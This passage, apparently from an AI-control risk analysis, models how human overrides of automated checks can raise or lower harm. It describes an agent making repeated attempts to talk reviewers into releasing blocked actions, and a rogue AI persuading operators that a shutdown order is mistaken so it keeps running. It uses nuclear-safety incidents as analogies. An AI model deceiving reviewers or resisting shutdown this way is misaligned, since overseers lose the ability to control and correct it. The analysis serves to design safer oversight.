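Adding the same person nearly triples the risk when the automated check is strong, but cuts it by more than a third when the check is weak. A strong check blocks many harmful actions, which the person may release by mistake, and leaves few for the person to catch. An organisation that improves its automated checks should therefore review who can override them, because an arrangement that used to lower the risk may now raise it.

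A skilled persuader would probably make people refuse less and release more, lowering *r* and raising *q* together, since the quiz experiments suggested that people become more willing to accept whatever an AI argues for. If persuasion lowers *r* from 0.5 to 0.2 alongside the strong check, the highest safe value of *q* falls from about 1% to 0.4%. None of the persuasion experiments measured *q* for trained staff guarding a rule, so nobody knows whether a real security team would stay within these limits.

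Employers also influence *r* by choosing whom to keep. Tegmark writes that armed forces stage fake alerts and replace people who refuse to follow launch protocols. If so, the remaining crews are less likely than other people to refuse an order, whether it is genuine or mistaken.

The model includes only harmful actions, so it leaves out the valid work that overrides are meant to release. An organisation has to weigh the harm from blocking that work against the harm from false releases, and it may reasonably accept a higher risk of deception when the work is urgent.

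### Repeated attempts and several approvers

A value of *q* that looks safe for one attempt may be far too high if the agent can keep trying. If *q* is 0.01 and the agent makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.39. Alongside the strong check, the total risk would be about 0.40, compared with 0.02 for the check alone. To stay under the limit over 50 attempts, the chance of success on each attempt would need to be below about 1 in 5,000.

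The risk of nuclear war builds up in the same way. *less hollywood more car crash*, an article from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, says that cool heads tend to prevail at each stage of a crisis, but that there have been many crises. Baum and colleagues calculate that an event with a constant rate of 0.01 a year has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a century. An AI agent could make a hundred attempts in an afternoon, and if each carried an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one failure would also be about 63%.

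Attempts on the same reviewer are not really independent. A reviewer who has caught the agent in a lie may trust it less, as the quiz takers did after resisting one of Claude's false arguments. But a reviewer who has refused 49 times may give in because they are tired. Attempts are closest to independent when each goes to a different reviewer who knows nothing of the earlier refusals, so an organisation should keep a shared record of refusals and limit the number of appeals.

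Requiring several people to approve an action helps if they judge separately. Suppose three people must all agree, and each has a 0.35 chance of refusing a harmful request, the share of volunteers who stopped before the end in Milgram's 1963 experiment. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.65³, or about 0.73. If they always give the same answer, because they read the same misleading summary or copy whoever answers first, the chance stays at 0.35.

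More approvers also block more valid work. If each of them wrongly refuses 5% of good requests, three independent approvers will block about 14%.

In Milgram's experiment, seeing others refuse made people much more likely to stop. That matters less where every approver must agree, because a single refusal blocks the action. But one person's approval may encourage the others to approve, so each should answer before seeing what the rest have decided.

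Approvers can also fail together by not doing their job. In August 2007 an American B-52 bomber carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to another base, apparently without its crew knowing. Lewis and colleagues report that three groups in turn should have verified what was in the missiles, but staff did not follow the procedure. The three checks were separate on paper, so an outsider multiplying their failure rates would have thought such a flight almost impossible.

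### Persuading people to refuse valid orders

The formula covers harmful actions that people ought to stop. A rogue AI might also want people not to act, especially when they have been ordered to shut it down. It would not need to resist the shutdown itself if it could convince the operator that the order was mistaken or illegitimate. It could say that a faulty sensor had raised the alarm, or that the manager who gave the order was covering up a crime, and it could cite Petrov's example in support.

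Some of what protected people in the earlier cases would work against them here. The maintainer kept the harmful code out by doing nothing, but an operator who does nothing about a shutdown order leaves the AI running. Following the advice to wait when in doubt would give the AI more time. Teaching staff to question orders could also make them easier to persuade.

An operator who can veto a shutdown can in effect override the safeguard, because the veto lets an AI keep running after an automatic check has triggered a stop. Suppose an automatic cut-off fails to stop a dangerous system 2% of the time. If an operator must confirm each shutdown, and the AI talks the operator out of it 10% of the time, the failure rate rises to about 12%. If the operator can instead trigger a shutdown but never prevent one, and does so in half the cases where the cut-off fails, the rate falls to 1%. Giving people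 the power to stop a system but not to keep it running removes most of what the AI could gain by persuasion. It also makes false shutdowns more common, which may be a serious problem in a hospital or a power grid.

The harm from refusing a valid order is hard to find in the historical record. Lewis and colleagues describe how, during a NATO exercise in November 1983, Soviet intelligence analysts received warnings that war might be imminent and apparently did not pass them to senior officials. They quote a historian who attributed this to either "common sense or incompetence". No attack was coming, so the silence did no harm and may have done some good. If the warnings had been true, the same silence, perhaps for the same reasons, would have been a disastrous failure.

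### Relaxed checks and fast actions

The claim that a veto can't raise the risk assumes that *g* stays the same when a person joins the process. Engineers who know that someone will look at every request may put less work into the automated check, or set it to let more through. With *r* at 0.5, adding the veto raises the risk if the check then passes more than twice as many harmful actions as before. If *g* rises from 0.02 to 0.05, the risk with the veto is 0.025, which is higher than the 0.02 from the original check alone.

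People who rely on other safeguards can make the same mistake. In 2013 the US Air Force punished two missile officers for leaving a blast door open while one of the crew slept, and other officers told the Associated Press that this happened more often than the two known cases. The Air Force insisted that the missiles had been safe because of other protections. It may have been right, but if the staff responsible for each protection reason this way, they may all relax at the same time.

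Some actions also finish before anyone can review them. Suppose 80% of the harmful actions that pass the strong check are too fast for human review. A person who refuses half of the rest lowers the risk only from 0.02 to 0.018. An action's speed does not prevent a person from overriding a block, because the action stays blocked until someone releases it. The agent can therefore take as long as it likes to prepare its argument for release and choose when to make it.
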